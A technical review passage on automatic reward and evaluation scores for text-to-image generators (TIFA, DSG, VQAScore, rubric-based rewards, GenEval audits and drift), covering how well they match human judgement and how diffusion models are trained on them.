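Detectors and text recognition cannot check a prompt such as "a dolphin riding a bike". For such prompts, Black and colleagues had the VLM LLaVA describe each image by asking it "what is happening in this image?". They then used BERTScore to measure how similar the description was in meaning to the prompt. BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word, or piece of a word, into a vector that depends on its context. They used the recall version, which finds the closest match in the description for each word of the prompt and averages the similarities. Details missing from the description therefore lower the score, while extra ones have little effect.

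For the three-apple image, LLaVA might output "three red apples and a blue cup on a table". "Red", "apples", "blue" and "cup" all have close matches. "Two" is matched with "three", which is wrong but similar in meaning, so the score falls only slightly. "Left" has no good match because the description omits the apples' position, even though they are in the right place, and a correct image could be penalized for the same reason.

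Black and colleagues also note that small changes in BERTScore can correspond to large differences in relevance. Training on this reward made their images of animals riding bikes, playing chess and washing dishes match the prompts better, but nearly all the images also became more like cartoons. The researchers suggest that such scenes may be more common as cartoons in the generator's training data, or that LLaVA may recognise simple cartoons more easily, which would be a fault in the reward.

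### Questions about each part of the prompt

Asking more specific questions about the image avoids relying on what a description happens to mention. *TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses the language model GPT-3 to write these questions. GPT-3 splits the prompt into elements and writes two questions for each, one whose answer is "yes" and one whose answer is the element itself. For the number in the apple prompt, these might be "are there two apples?" and "how many apples are there?", the second with a list of choices. Another language model answers the questions from the prompt alone, and TIFA discards any on which the two models disagree. A visual question-answering model then answers the remaining questions from the image, and the score is the share of its answers that match GPT-3's.

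The apple prompt has six elements: apples, cup, two, red, blue and left of. If the filter keeps all 12 questions, the three-apple image fails the two about the number of apples and scores 10/12, or 0.83. If the filter removes one of those two, the same image scores 10/11, or 0.91. The weight of an error therefore depends partly on how many questions cover it.

The answers can also be wrong. mPLUG, the best of the five models that Hu and colleagues tested for TIFA, agreed with people on 84.5% of 1,029 questions. At that rate, about two of the 12 answers would be wrong on average, the same number that the extra apple causes. Newer VLMs should make fewer mistakes, and the method works with any of them.

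Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Davidsonian Scene Graph*, identified two other problems. Some of TIFA's questions cover more than one fact or repeat each other, and question-answering models can contradict themselves, for instance by answering that an image has no motorcycle and then that the motorcycle is blue. Their method, DSG, uses a language model in three steps. It first breaks the prompt into single facts, then turns each fact into a yes-or-no question, and finally records which questions depend on others. The apple prompt gives six questions:

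| Question | Depends on |
|---|---|
| 1. Are there apples? | – |
| 2. Is there a cup? | – |
| 3. Are there two apples? | 1 |
| 4. Are the apples red? | 1 |
| 5. Is the cup blue? | 2 |
| 6. Are the apples left of the cup? | 1 and 2 |

If the answer to a question is no, DSG skips every question that depends on it. The three-apple image fails only question 3 and scores 5/6, again 0.83. An image of two red apples and no cup fails question 4, so DSG skips questions 5 and 6. The score is 3/6 if skipped questions count as failures and 3/4 if they are left out of the average, so anyone using DSG as a reward has to specify which rule applies.

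On 30 prompts, experts judged that 96.5% of DSG's questions covered a single fact, compared with 78.5% of TIFA's. They also found that 97.5% of DSG's questions had no duplicates, compared with 65.4% of TIFA's. Some of TIFA's repetition is deliberate, because Hu and colleagues wrote two questions per element to make the score less sensitive to wording.

VQAScore, a method from 2024, puts the whole prompt into one question, such as "Does this figure show 'two red apples left of a blue cup'?". The score is the probability that a VLM assigns to the answer "yes". This takes one call, gives a continuous score and avoids a separate step in which a language model could leave out part of the prompt. The score for the three-apple image depends entirely on how much the extra apple lowers the VLM's confidence. A score of 0.6 could result from a wrong count, a wrong colour or a correct but blurred picture.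 Soft-TIFA, which Kamath and colleagues use with GenEval 2, combines the two ideas by taking a probability for each separate question.

### Ten criteria for each prompt

A rubric is a list of criteria for grading an image, which can include realism and style as well as the facts in the prompt. Feng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RubricRL*, had the language model o4-mini write criteria for each prompt. They queried it several times, listing the aspects to consider in a different order each time, and then had it choose the ten most important criteria. The same model looks at each image and gives every criterion a 1 if the image fully satisfies it and a 0 if not. The reward is the average:

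R = (y_1 + y_2 + … + y_10) / 10

The paper's abstract describes a weighting that adapts to the prompt, but this formula weights every criterion equally, so any emphasis has to come from the choice of criteria. For example, the three-apple image scores 0.9 if one criterion covers the number of apples and 0.8 if two do.

Feng and colleagues trained four generators on this reward and on several older rewards, keeping the training method the same for each generator. Two of the generators, built on the language models Phi3 and Qwen2.5, produce an image token by token, and the other two are flow models. The table gives the GenEval scores of all four as percentages.

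| Generator | Before training | Trained on CLIPScore | Trained on HPSv2 | Trained on RubricRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi3 | 76.2 | 80.9 | 80.4 | 84.7 |
| Qwen2.5 | 52.4 | 56.7 | 55.6 | 60.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 84.1 | 85.2 | 79.4 | 90.9 |
| FLUX.1 Dev | 81.2 | 85.2 | 80.2 | 89.7 |

RubricRL gave the highest score each time, while HPSv2 lowered the scores of both flow models. This is good evidence that rewarding separate criteria improves composition more than rewarding overall preference, although GenEval tests the same kinds of detail that the criteria cover.

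The results for counting were less consistent. The Phi3 generator's counting score rose from 45.6% to 61.3%, but the Qwen2.5 generator's fell from 25.0% to 24.7%. Feng and colleagues attribute this to o4-mini, which miscounts more often when the images are poor, as with tangled bicycles or overlapping zebras. In their human study, o4-mini agreed with people on 94.8% of judgements, but that average covers many kinds of criteria and can hide a higher error rate on counts.

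### Rules learned from preferences

Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, use one list of rules for all prompts and learn the rules from human choices. They start with 256 pairs of images from HPDv3 or Pick-a-Pic. For each pair, the VLM Gemini 3 Flash explains why people preferred one image and turns the explanation into general rules. A second VLM, usually Qwen3-VL-8B, then checks every image against every rule. Its score s_j for rule j is the probability it assigns to "yes", and the reward is a weighted sum:

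R = w_1·s_1 + w_2·s_2 + … + w_N·s_N

The weights come from logistic regression. Write Δs_j for the preferred image's score on rule j minus the rejected image's score. The regression minimises

−Σ log σ(Σ_j w_j·Δs_j) + λ·Σ_j |w_j|

where the outer sum runs over the pairs. The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss applied to the weighted sum. The second term charges for every weight, which pushes the weights of redundant or uninformative rules to zero. The method keeps at most 20 rules with positive weights. It then finds pairs that these rules rank wrongly, has Gemini write new rules to explain the mistakes, and fits the weights again, for ten rounds in all. The process takes two to four hours on four graphics cards and trains no neural network. The small number of pairs slightly understates the data involved, because an existing reward model helps to select them.

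Kao and colleagues first tested the rules on 1,000 expert-labelled pairs from MMRB2, a benchmark for reward models. With rules learned from HPDv3, Qwen3-VL-8B chose the preferred image in 62.5% of pairs, compared with 59.4% for HPSv3. On HPDv3's own test set, HPSv3 scored 74.0% and the learned rules 63.9%. On Pick-a-Pic, their paper gives PickScore 63.8% and HPSv2 70.5%, but HPSv3's paper gives the reverse, and the two models' HPDv3 results are reversed in the same way. The rows were probably swapped, which would put PickScore at 70.5% on Pick-a-Pic, against 63.2% for the learned rules.

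The more important test used the rules as a training reward. Kao and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Liu and colleagues' method, changing only the reward. The rewards they compared included AutoRule, an earlier method for text that also extracts rules from explanations but weights them equally. The table gives overall scores on TIIF and UniGenBench++, two benchmarks of how well generators follow instructions, each with short and long versions of its prompts.

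| Reward | TIIF, short | TIIF, long | UniGenBench++, short | UniGenBench++, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.3 | 62.7 | 61.0 | 64.0 |
| HPSv3 | 68.8 | 64.3 | 58.8 | 62.6 |
| AutoRule, from HPDv3 | 69.1 | 67.2 | 62.1 | 66.3 |
| AutoRubric-T2I, from HPDv3 | 71.6 | 67.9 | 62.7 | 66.9 |
| PickScore | 68.3 | 66.1 | 61.0 | 64.4 |
| AutoRule, from Pick-a-Pic | 68.3 | 65.3 | 62.0 | 65.8 |
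| AutoRubric-T2I, from Pick-a-Pic | 70.8 | 69.0 | 62.4 | 67.7 |

AutoRubric-T2I beat the matching preference score in all eight comparisons, by 1.4 to 4.3 points. HPSv3 predicted choices on its own test set far better than the rules did, yet training on it lowered both UniGenBench++ scores below the base model's. AutoRubric-T2I's lead over AutoRule was smaller, at 0.4 to 3.7 points, and was below one point in four of the eight comparisons. The paper gives no error bars for these scores, so it is clearer that written rules beat a single preference score than that learned weights beat equal ones.

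The gains were uneven across categories. On TIIF's short prompts, the score for written text rose from 45.7 to 65.2 with the HPDv3 rules and to 69.7 with the Pick-a-Pic rules. On UniGenBench++'s short prompts, the score for the same category rose from 15.5 to 16.7 with the HPDv3 rules but fell to 14.1 with the Pick-a-Pic rules. Scores for spatial and other relations barely changed on TIIF's short prompts, from 76.6 to 76.2 and 77.2 respectively, but on UniGenBench++'s they rose from 66.8 to 71.8 and 70.1. Neither set of results includes a separate score for counting.

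Thirty graduate students also compared images from the base model and from three generators, one trained on a preference score, one on AutoRule and one on AutoRubric-T2I. They chose the AutoRubric-T2I image in 44.8% of 600 votes, compared with 25% expected by chance. The paper's 95% interval, 40.7% to 48.9%, is about what 600 independent votes would give. There were only 20 prompts, and votes on the same four images are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

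Under the published rules, a wrong count can also have little effect on the reward. In the list learned from Pick-a-Pic, only one rule mentions numbers, as part of following all instructions, and its weight is 0.22 out of a total of about 9.8. If the third apple lowers the probability of "yes" on that rule from 0.9 to 0.1, the reward falls by about 0.18. The rule against smudged textures and similar artefacts has a weight of 1.14, so a drop from 0.9 to 0.7 on that rule lowers the reward more, by about 0.23. One rule learned from HPDv3, with a weight of 0.76, even puts atmosphere and composition above "literal semantic accuracy, such as text fidelity or object counts" when the picture is much more attractive. The rules reproduce the preference for beauty in the data they were learned from, but a developer can see which rule expresses it and delete or reweight that rule.

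### Cost, ties and blind spots

The table compares the scores on the three-apple image. The results assume that every detector and VLM answers correctly.

| Score | Work per image | Result for three apples | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval-style check | One detector pass, plus CLIP for each colour | 0 | Anything outside its categories and simple relations |
| Count reward | One detector pass | 0.5 | Everything except the number |
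| Description and BERTScore | One VLM description and one text comparison | Slightly lower than for two apples | Details missing from the description |
| TIFA | 12 questions | 0.83 | Anything without a question |
| DSG | Up to 6 questions | 0.83 | Anything without a question |
| VQAScore | One question | A probability | Which part is wrong |
| RubricRL | 10 criteria | 0.9 or 0.8 | Details outside the ten criteria |
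| AutoRubric-T2I | 20 rules | A small drop in a weighted sum | Details that no rule covers specifically |

These methods differ greatly in how much computation they need. In 2023, mPLUG took about a quarter of a second per question and 1.6 seconds per image. Hu and colleagues considered this fast enough for training because generating the image took longer. Kao and colleagues estimate that their 20 rules need about 21 times as much computation per image as a preference score built on a VLM, and about 3,400 times as much as one built on CLIP. A training run with 10,000 prompts and four images per prompt would need 800,000 rule checks, although these can run in parallel. As tested, RubricRL also depends on a company's interface, which adds a fee for every image.

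Scores with few possible values often tie. An image with three apples and one with four both score 0 on the GenEval-style check and 0.83 on TIFA and DSG, and only the count reward separates them. DSG also gives 0.83 to an image with two apples and a green cup. When Kao and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B rate each image directly, without rules, the right image scored higher in 26.5% of the MMRB2 pairs. Counting each tie as half a success raised this to 58.0%, so 63% of the pairs were ties.

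Probabilities almost never tie, so VQAScore and AutoRubric-T2I can rank nearly any two images. But a small difference may be noise, such as a VLM's slightly greater confidence about a brighter picture. Averaging also lets an image with one serious error keep most of its score. A generator that always draws three apples gets 0.83 from DSG on this prompt, even though its images never match the prompt.

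Extra content is the hardest error for these methods to detect. If the image also contained a banana, the GenEval-style check, TIFA and DSG would all give the same result as before, because they cover only what the prompt mentions. A rubric can penalize unrequested objects, but only if the model that writes it includes a criterion for them. Text in the image can also mislead a VLM, which affects every method here that uses one.

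## How well the scores agree with human judgement

A score is useful as a reward only if it ranks images roughly as people would. To check this, researchers compare the scores with human judgements of the same images. The tests below use images that nobody had optimised against the score being tested, so they measure its accuracy before an optimiser can exploit its errors.

### Ways of asking people

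The simplest way to collect human judgements is to ask a yes-or-no question. For their audit of GenEval, Kamath and colleagues asked annotators whether each image matched its prompt and, separately, whether its objects were well formed. They analysed only the first answer, and included the second question so that annotators would not reject an accurate image for being ugly.

Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, compared four ways of collecting human judgements, using 2,000 prompts, four generators and more than 100,000 annotations. Depending on the method, annotators rated how well an image matched its prompt from 1 to 5, marked which words of the prompt the image showed, answered a list of DSG-style questions, or chose between two images side by side.

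The more detailed methods gave more consistent answers. Wiles and colleagues measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. On prompts from existing datasets, alpha was 0.66 to 0.82 for marking words, 0.57 to 0.72 for the questions, and 0.36 to 0.78 for the ratings. For side-by-side choices, it was below 0.5 in six of 12 comparisons between generators.

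Even when annotators answer consistently, badly written questions can make the score wrong. For the prompt "a bridge with no cars on it", the language model that wrote the questions mishandled the negation and generated a question about whether there were cars. Annotators correctly answered no, so images that fully matched the prompt scored only 0.5.

The annotation method also affected how the generators ranked. On the prompts from existing datasets, Google's Muse beat Imagen when annotators marked words, Imagen beat Muse when they compared images side by side, and the other two methods showed no significant difference. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had the second-highest average of the four generators for word marking and for ratings, but the lowest for the list of questions. On a separate set of prompts that Wiles and colleagues designed to cover specific skills, it came last by every method.

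Some disagreement came from prompts that are hard to judge because they need special knowledge (a bottle of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink) or are subjective ("a futuristic sculpture"). The methods agreed more often on the 1,256 prompts where annotators were most consistent, although those prompts may also be easier for generators.

### Correlation, pairwise accuracy and AUROC

Researchers use three main measures to compare a score with human judgements:

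- Spearman correlation measures how closely two rankings match, from 1 for the same order through 0 for no relation to −1 for the reverse order.
- Pairwise accuracy is the share of image pairs in which the score favours the image that people prefer.
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct image scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 50%.

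A score can do well on one measure and badly on another. The table gives some of Wiles and colleagues' results, with Spearman correlations against the 1-to-5 ratings and pairwise accuracy against the side-by-side choices. The models in brackets write and answer the questions.

| Score | Correlation, existing prompts | Pairwise accuracy, existing prompts | Correlation, skill prompts | Pairwise accuracy, skill prompts |
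|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.16 | 54.4% | 0.18 | 67.2% |
| TIFA (PaLM-2, PaLI) | 0.34 | 41.7% | 0.32 | 53.2% |
| DSG (PaLM-2, PaLI) | 0.47 | 49.6% | 0.45 | 58.1% |
| Gecko (PaLM-2, PaLI) | 0.55 | 62.1% | 0.52 | 74.6% |
| VQAScore (Gemini Flash) | 0.54 | 73.1% | 0.57 | 76.5% |
| Gecko (Gemini Flash) | 0.58 | 72.2% | 0.59 | 78.8% |

TIFA's correlation with human ratings was about twice CLIP's, but CLIP was better at picking which of two images people preferred. This is probably because TIFA often gives both images the same score, which lowers the correlation only slightly but makes it impossible to choose between them. An optimiser has to choose between images for the same prompt, so pairwise accuracy is the more relevant measure for a reward.

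The Gecko score in the table is Wiles and colleagues' own refinement of TIFA. A language model marks every part of the prompt that an image could show, then writes a question for each one. Another model removes questions that the prompt does not support, which was the change that helped most. The score also uses the probability of each answer, whereas TIFA counts answers only as right or wrong.

How well a score agrees with human ratings depends on the models behind it as well as the method. On 160 images from the original TIFA paper, TIFA's correlation with human ratings was 0.60 when it used GPT-3 and mPLUG but 0.43 when it used PaLM and PaLI. A published correlation for "TIFA" or "VQAScore" therefore applies only to the models the researchers used.

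### Images with a known number of errors

A score can correlate well with human ratings while missing small errors if some images in the test are far worse than others. Saxon, Jahara and colleagues (2024), in *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?*, argued that earlier tests had this weakness because they used images that were easy to tell apart and weak baseline scores. Their benchmark, T2IScoreScore, replaces ratings with a count of errors.

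For each prompt, T2IScoreScore has increasingly wrong images arranged in what Saxon and colleagues call a semantic error graph. For "two red apples left of a blue cup", the graph might go from a correct image to images with three red apples, then to images with three green apples. In another branch, the first error might be that the apples are to the right of the cup. A good score should fall with each added error, and the scores at different points on the graph should differ by more than chance.

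TIFA, DSG and two other VLM-based scores did not significantly outperform CLIPScore on these tests. They did particularly poorly on a hard subset of errors that generators had produced naturally. This fits Wiles and colleagues' finding that CLIP beat TIFA and DSG at choosing between pairs. But both results involve VLMs from 2024 or earlier, and in Wiles and colleagues' tests the scores built on the newer Gemini Flash were far ahead of CLIP.

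### Newer judges and harder pairs

Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, tested scores on images from newer generators, including GPT-Image-1, Imagen 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Their benchmark, MMRB2, supplied the test pairs for AutoRubric-T2I. To build it, they had nine VLMs judge each pair of images in both orders, and discarded pairs on which at least 90% of the judgements agreed. Three professional annotators then compared the images in each remaining pair on a seven-point scale. Hu and colleagues dropped pairs on which the annotators disagreed widely or had no clear preference, and kept 1,000 pairs for text-to-image generation. On those pairs, the annotators agreed with one another 95.3% of the time.

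| Judge | Agreement with people on MMRB2 |
|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 51.0% |
| ImageReward | 54.0% |
| HPSv2 | 54.7% |
| VQAScore (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | 58.3% |
| PickScore | 58.6% |
| UnifiedReward | 59.8% |
| HPSv3 | 60.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% |

The selection exaggerates the gap between judges and people because it removed pairs that were easy for VLMs or hard for people. The ranking of the judges is more informative than the size of that gap. The strongest general VLMs, given only instructions and two images, did better than every specialised score. Smaller VLMs did not, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, at 50.4%, was no better than CLIPScore or guessing. HPSv3 reached 60.2%, compared with 76.9% on its own test set. Hu and colleagues suggest that several of the specialised scores were trained on images from older generators and are less accurate on newer ones.

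The judges agreed with people less often when both candidates came from the same generator, as they usually do in optimisation. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people on 79.7% of pairs from two different generators but on only 70.4% of pairs from the same one. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the best open judge, agreement fell from 71.0% to 59.1%. Agreement also depended on the type of prompt. The supplement to the conference version, *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (2026), reports agreement of 47% to 66% on prompts from WISE, a benchmark that requires world knowledge, but 73% to 74% for the top judges on prompts from OneIG-Bench. Asking a judge the same question nine times and taking the majority answer raised agreement by at most about one percentage point.

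VLMs that were more accurate on MMRB2 were also generally more useful as judges. Hu and colleagues had seven VLMs each choose the best of eight candidate images. Those with higher MMRB2 accuracy generally produced larger gains on another benchmark, with a correlation above 0.8.

Disagreement between people limits how closely any judge can match them. In *ImagenWorld* (2026), the Spearman correlation between a VLM's ratings and human ratings was 0.70 for relevance to the prompt and 0.57 for coherence, close to the correlations between individual people. But the VLM agreed with people less than they agreed with each other about visual defects, and it was too lenient about flaws such as unreadable text. *Visual Generation in the New Era* gives a similar range of 0.57 to 0.75 for VLM judges, and adds that they tend to favour AI-generated content. VLMs also perform poorly on rare Chinese characters,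 so the developers of the image generator LongCat-Image went back to text-recognition software to check them.

Overall agreement does not show whether a judge tends to pass images that people reject or fail images that they accept. *NegT2IBench* (2026), a benchmark of prompts containing negation, compared several judges with human decisions on 600 images, of which people accepted 206. Qwen3-VL-32B passed 32 images that people rejected, about one in six of all those it passed, and failed 37 that people accepted. The older model mPLUG failed 170 of the 206 images that people accepted. It still agreed with people on 69% of all images, but a judge would reach 66% by failing every image. When a judge is used as a reward, wrongly passed images are the greater concern because an optimiser can make them more common.

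Visual aids can make a judge much more accurate. For their GenOlympiad benchmark, Hu and colleagues had a VLM help draw boxes around objects, or lines extending a compass needle, and check that the marks were in the right place. A program then counted or measured the marks. On 117 difficult questions, this raised agreement with people from 68.4% to 91.5%. The method needed an average of 59.5 VLM calls per image, and it gives no score when it cannot place the marks reliably.

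### The GenEval audit

When GenEval came out in 2023, it agreed with people on 83% of images, and on 91% of those where all the annotators gave the same answer. In December 2025, Kamath and colleagues tested it again with eight generators released between 2022 and 2025. They collected judgements on one image from each generator for each of the 553 prompts. For six of the generators, they repeated this with prompts that a language model had rewritten to add detail. Three annotators judged each image, giving 23,226 annotations in total.

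| Generator | People | GenEval | Difference | People, rewritten prompts | GenEval, rewritten prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 42.5 | 44.8 | −2.4 | – | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 56.6 | 53.5 | 3.1 | – | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 75.2 | 69.8 | 5.4 | 85.9 | 79.2 | 6.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 77.0 | 69.6 | 7.4 | 92.8 | 82.5 | 10.3 |
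| FLUX.1-dev | 73.1 | 62.9 | 10.1 | 95.3 | 79.6 | 15.7 |
| Bagel | 87.7 | 78.8 | 8.9 | 95.1 | 86.1 | 9.0 |
| Qwen-Image | 92.4 | 81.4 | 11.0 | 94.8 | 87.2 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 93.1 | 75.4 | 17.7 | 96.7 | 82.1 | 14.6 |

GenEval scores were within about three points of human judgements for the two oldest generators, but 17.7 points too low for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. An error of this size matters because papers often report improvements of two or three points on GenEval.

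The errors also changed the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored below Bagel and Qwen-Image on GenEval, but people ranked it first. With rewritten prompts, FLUX.1-dev scored almost three points below Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large on GenEval but 2.5 points above it when people judged the images. Adding the same correction to every score would therefore not fix the benchmark.

People judged at least 94.8% of the images from each of FLUX.1-dev, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image to be correct when the prompts were rewritten, so there was little improvement left for GenEval to measure. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) cites these results to caution that a GenEval score below 0.95 does not necessarily mean a generator follows prompts less well.

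For the newer generators, most of the images that GenEval fails are correct. With rewritten prompts, GenEval failed 17.9% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image's images and people rejected 3.3%, so people must have accepted at least four in five of the images it failed. Gemini is the most extreme case in the audit, but the same calculation gives at least 59% for Qwen-Image.

Such mistakes carry over into any work that relies on GenEval. *LEDGE* (2026), a study of how systems correct their own images, turns GenEval's reasons for failing an image into editing instructions. If the detector finds two handbags where the prompt requires four, the instruction is to add two more. But if the image already has four and the detector missed two, following that instruction would spoil a correct image. *LEDGE* notes this problem and checks the diagnoses against human inspection and other judges.

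### Why a fixed judge drifts

Benchmark drift is the growing disagreement between a benchmark's fixed judge and people as generators change. Part of it is simple arithmetic. Suppose a judge is right about 83% of correct images and 83% of incorrect ones. People accepted 42.5% of Stable Diffusion 2.1's images, so the judge would pass

0.83 × 42.5% + 0.17 × 57.5% = 45%

This is close to the true figure, because the correct images it fails and the incorrect ones it passes nearly cancel out. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, where people accepted 93.1%, the same judge would pass

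0.83 × 93.1% + 0.17 × 6.9% = 78%

The result is now about 15 points too low, since few incorrect images remain for the judge to pass by mistake. A judge's score can therefore fall further below the human score as generators improve, even if the judge's error rates never change. The example is rough because GenEval's real error rates may not be equal, but it suggests that much of the 17.7-point gap could arise this way.

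GenEval is also less accurate on images from newer generators, which produce scenes and viewpoints that its detector handles less reliably. People gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Qwen-Image almost the same score, 93.1% and 92.4%, but their GenEval scores were six points apart, so GenEval must make more mistakes on Gemini's images. GenEval's rules can also reject correct images. If a suitcase is under a table, for example, their bounding boxes may overlap too much for GenEval to accept the position.

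Replacing the detector with a VLM does not solve this permanently. Kamath and colleagues tested VQAScore with three VLMs released in August 2024, January 2025 and September 2025. Each separated correct from incorrect images well for generators that predated it, but less well for later ones. Better generators may also make subtler mistakes, which would be harder for any judge to spot. Kamath and colleagues recommend open VLMs over closed ones such as GPT-4o, because a company can change or withdraw a closed model and make earlier results impossible to reproduce.

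### GenEval 2 and Soft-TIFA

Kamath and colleagues designed GenEval 2 as a harder replacement for GenEval. It has 800 prompts, with 100 at each length from three to ten atoms. Templates combine 40 objects, half of them outside MS COCO's categories, with 18 attributes (colours, materials and patterns), nine relations, and numbers from two to seven. One prompt is for a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo.

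The human study covered half of the benchmark and used a checklist with one entry per atom. Only one annotator labelled each image, because three annotators had agreed unanimously on 91% of items in a pilot. Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts did best, getting 85.3% of atoms and 35.8% of whole prompts correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image followed with 84.4% and 32.3%. With about 400 images per generator, each whole-prompt figure has a margin of error of nearly five points, so the order of the two is uncertain. Qwen-Image drew 99% of the requested objects but placed only 60% of them correctly relative to one another.

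For automatic scoring, GenEval 2 uses Soft-TIFA. The templates that produce the prompts also produce one question per atom, so no language model can leave part of the prompt out. A VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, then gives a probability p for the correct answer to each question. Soft-TIFA combines the N probabilities in two ways:

AM = (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_N) / N

GM = (p_1 · p_2 · … · p_N)^(1/N)

The arithmetic mean (AM) estimates the share of atoms that are correct. The geometric mean (GM) falls more sharply when one atom is wrong, and Kamath and colleagues use it to measure success on whole prompts. Suppose the prompt specifies two red apples left of a blue cup, but the image shows three. If the VLM gives 0.95 to each of the five correct atoms and 0.1 to the count, AM is 0.81 and GM is 0.65.

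In the human study, Soft-TIFA's geometric mean had an AUROC of 94.5%, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA, all using the same VLM. It also lost less accuracy on generators newer than the VLM. Kamath and colleagues suggest that short questions about single atoms are less sensitive to changes in image style. However, the VLMs were stricter than people on verbs such as "chasing".

The AUROC may overstate how well Soft-TIFA would work as a reward. It compares correct and incorrect images across all prompts, and a correct image of three pink pigs is easy to tell from a failed attempt at a ten-atom scene. A reward has to distinguish between two attempts at the same prompt, which the MMRB2 results for images from a single generator suggest is harder.

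GM also can't be read as the percentage of correct prompts. In the apple example, it gives 0.65 to an image that fails its prompt. For all eight generators, GM was higher than the percentage of whole prompts that people judged correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image with the original prompts had an average GM of 44.6, while people judged 31.0% of whole prompts correct. AUROC does not measure this gap, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

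### Scores of generators in 2026

Several open generators tested in 2026 score in the low thirties on GenEval 2 when they make one attempt per prompt. *Is It the Agent or the Retry?* (Xu, Zeng and Zhao, 2026) reports a GM of 30.4 for Z-Image-Turbo, and *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) reports 34.2 for FLUX.2-Klein-9B. The generator in *UniEvo-VL* started at 33.0 and reached 35.5 after training on its own corrected images. These results are about the same as Qwen-Image's 33.8 in 2025. Reinforcement learning can produce higher scores, and *ExploreNet* (2026) reports 0.48 and 0.55 for two methods.

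Systems that check and revise their images do much better. Mun and colleagues' EPIC turns each prompt into a fixed list of requirements, tests every image against it, then edits the image or generates a new one. It raised FLUX.2-Klein-9B's GM from 34.2 to 71.5. Xu and colleagues cite 63.5 for GEMS, a system that plans and rewrites prompts for Z-Image-Turbo. Choosing the best of five Z-Image-Turbo images with the benchmark's own judge gave only 48.7, so GEMS probably gains from more than repeated attempts. But Kamath and colleagues tested Soft-TIFA only on ordinary outputs, so it may agree less with people on images that a system has revised until they pass a similar set of checks.

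Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-Bench*, compared 18 generators, including leading commercial ones, using Qwen3.6-27B as the judge. They trained it on labels from 80 annotators from art academies, who assessed images on 56 criteria, with at least three reviews per image. Li and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.92 between the judge's rankings and those of experts. GPT Image 2 came first, with 65.2 out of 100 on English prompts. Even the best generators scored below 44 on physical logic, anatomy, animals and contact between objects.

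Li and colleagues also criticise benchmarks that train their judge on another model's answers, as UniGenBench++ does with Gemini 2.5, because the judge learns that model's biases. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by training their own judge on human labels, but it is still a fixed model that learned from images available in 2026, so it will also need to be checked against human judgement as generators change.

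## Training the generator on a score

An optimiser can use any of these scores to change the generator's weights, even when the score has no gradient. The usual methods repeatedly generate images for a batch of prompts, score each image with the reward, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring images more likely. Computing the exact probability of a finished image is impractical, so these methods use a substitute, and they differ mainly in which one they choose.

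### Reward-weighted regression

The simplest method keeps the generator's ordinary training objective and applies it to the generator's own images, giving more weight to those that scored well. A common weight for image x is

w(x) = exp(r(x, c) / β) / Z

where Z makes the weights in a batch sum to one. The exponential is the factor by which the KL-penalised optimum multiplies the base model's probabilities. If training maximised the likelihood of the weighted images, one round with enough images and a flexible enough network would reach that optimum.

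Diffusion training minimises a denoising error rather than maximising the log-likelihood directly. This error comes from a bound on the log-likelihood, so lowering it for an image does not guarantee that the image's probability rises by the intended amount. Black and colleagues conclude that reward-weighted regression has no sound theoretical basis for diffusion models and optimises the expected reward only very approximately.

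The weights also cannot be negative, so the method never trains the generator directly against a wrong image. Suppose the generator draws four images for a prompt and only one is correct, giving rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. At β = 1, the correct image gets 48% of the weight and the three wrong ones share 52%. A smaller β gives more weight to the correct image. If all four are wrong, each gets 25%, and the generator trains on its own mistakes.

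Black and colleagues ran the method in rounds of 10,000 images, with 400 weight updates per round. A simpler version, which discarded the lowest-scoring 90% of images for each prompt and weighted the rest equally, did about as well. Updating more often on fewer images improved results at first, but going further made them worse. Neither version matched the reinforcement learning method that the same paper introduced.

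### Denoising as a series of decisions

Denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO) replaces the probability of the finished image with the probabilities of the individual denoising steps. The images are numbered from x_T, the starting noise, down to x_0, the finished image. At each step, the generator takes the prompt c, the step number t and the noisy image x_t, and its "decision" is the next image, x_{t−1}. Every decision receives a reward of zero except the last, which receives r(x_0, c).

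The probability of a whole path from noise to image is a product:

p(path) = p(x_T) · p(x_{T−1} | x_T, c) · … · p(x_0 | x_1, c)

The expected reward J is the sum over all paths of p(path) · r(x_0, c), or strictly an integral. Only p(path) depends on the weights, so the gradient of J is the sum of ∇p(path) · r(x_0, c). Because ∇p = p · ∇log p, this sum is again an average over paths that the generator can sample. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the starting noise drops out because its distribution does not depend on the weights:

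∇J = E[ r(x_0, c) · Σ_t ∇log p(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) ]

This is the REINFORCE formula, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. It contains the value of the reward but not its gradient, so the reward can be a black box.

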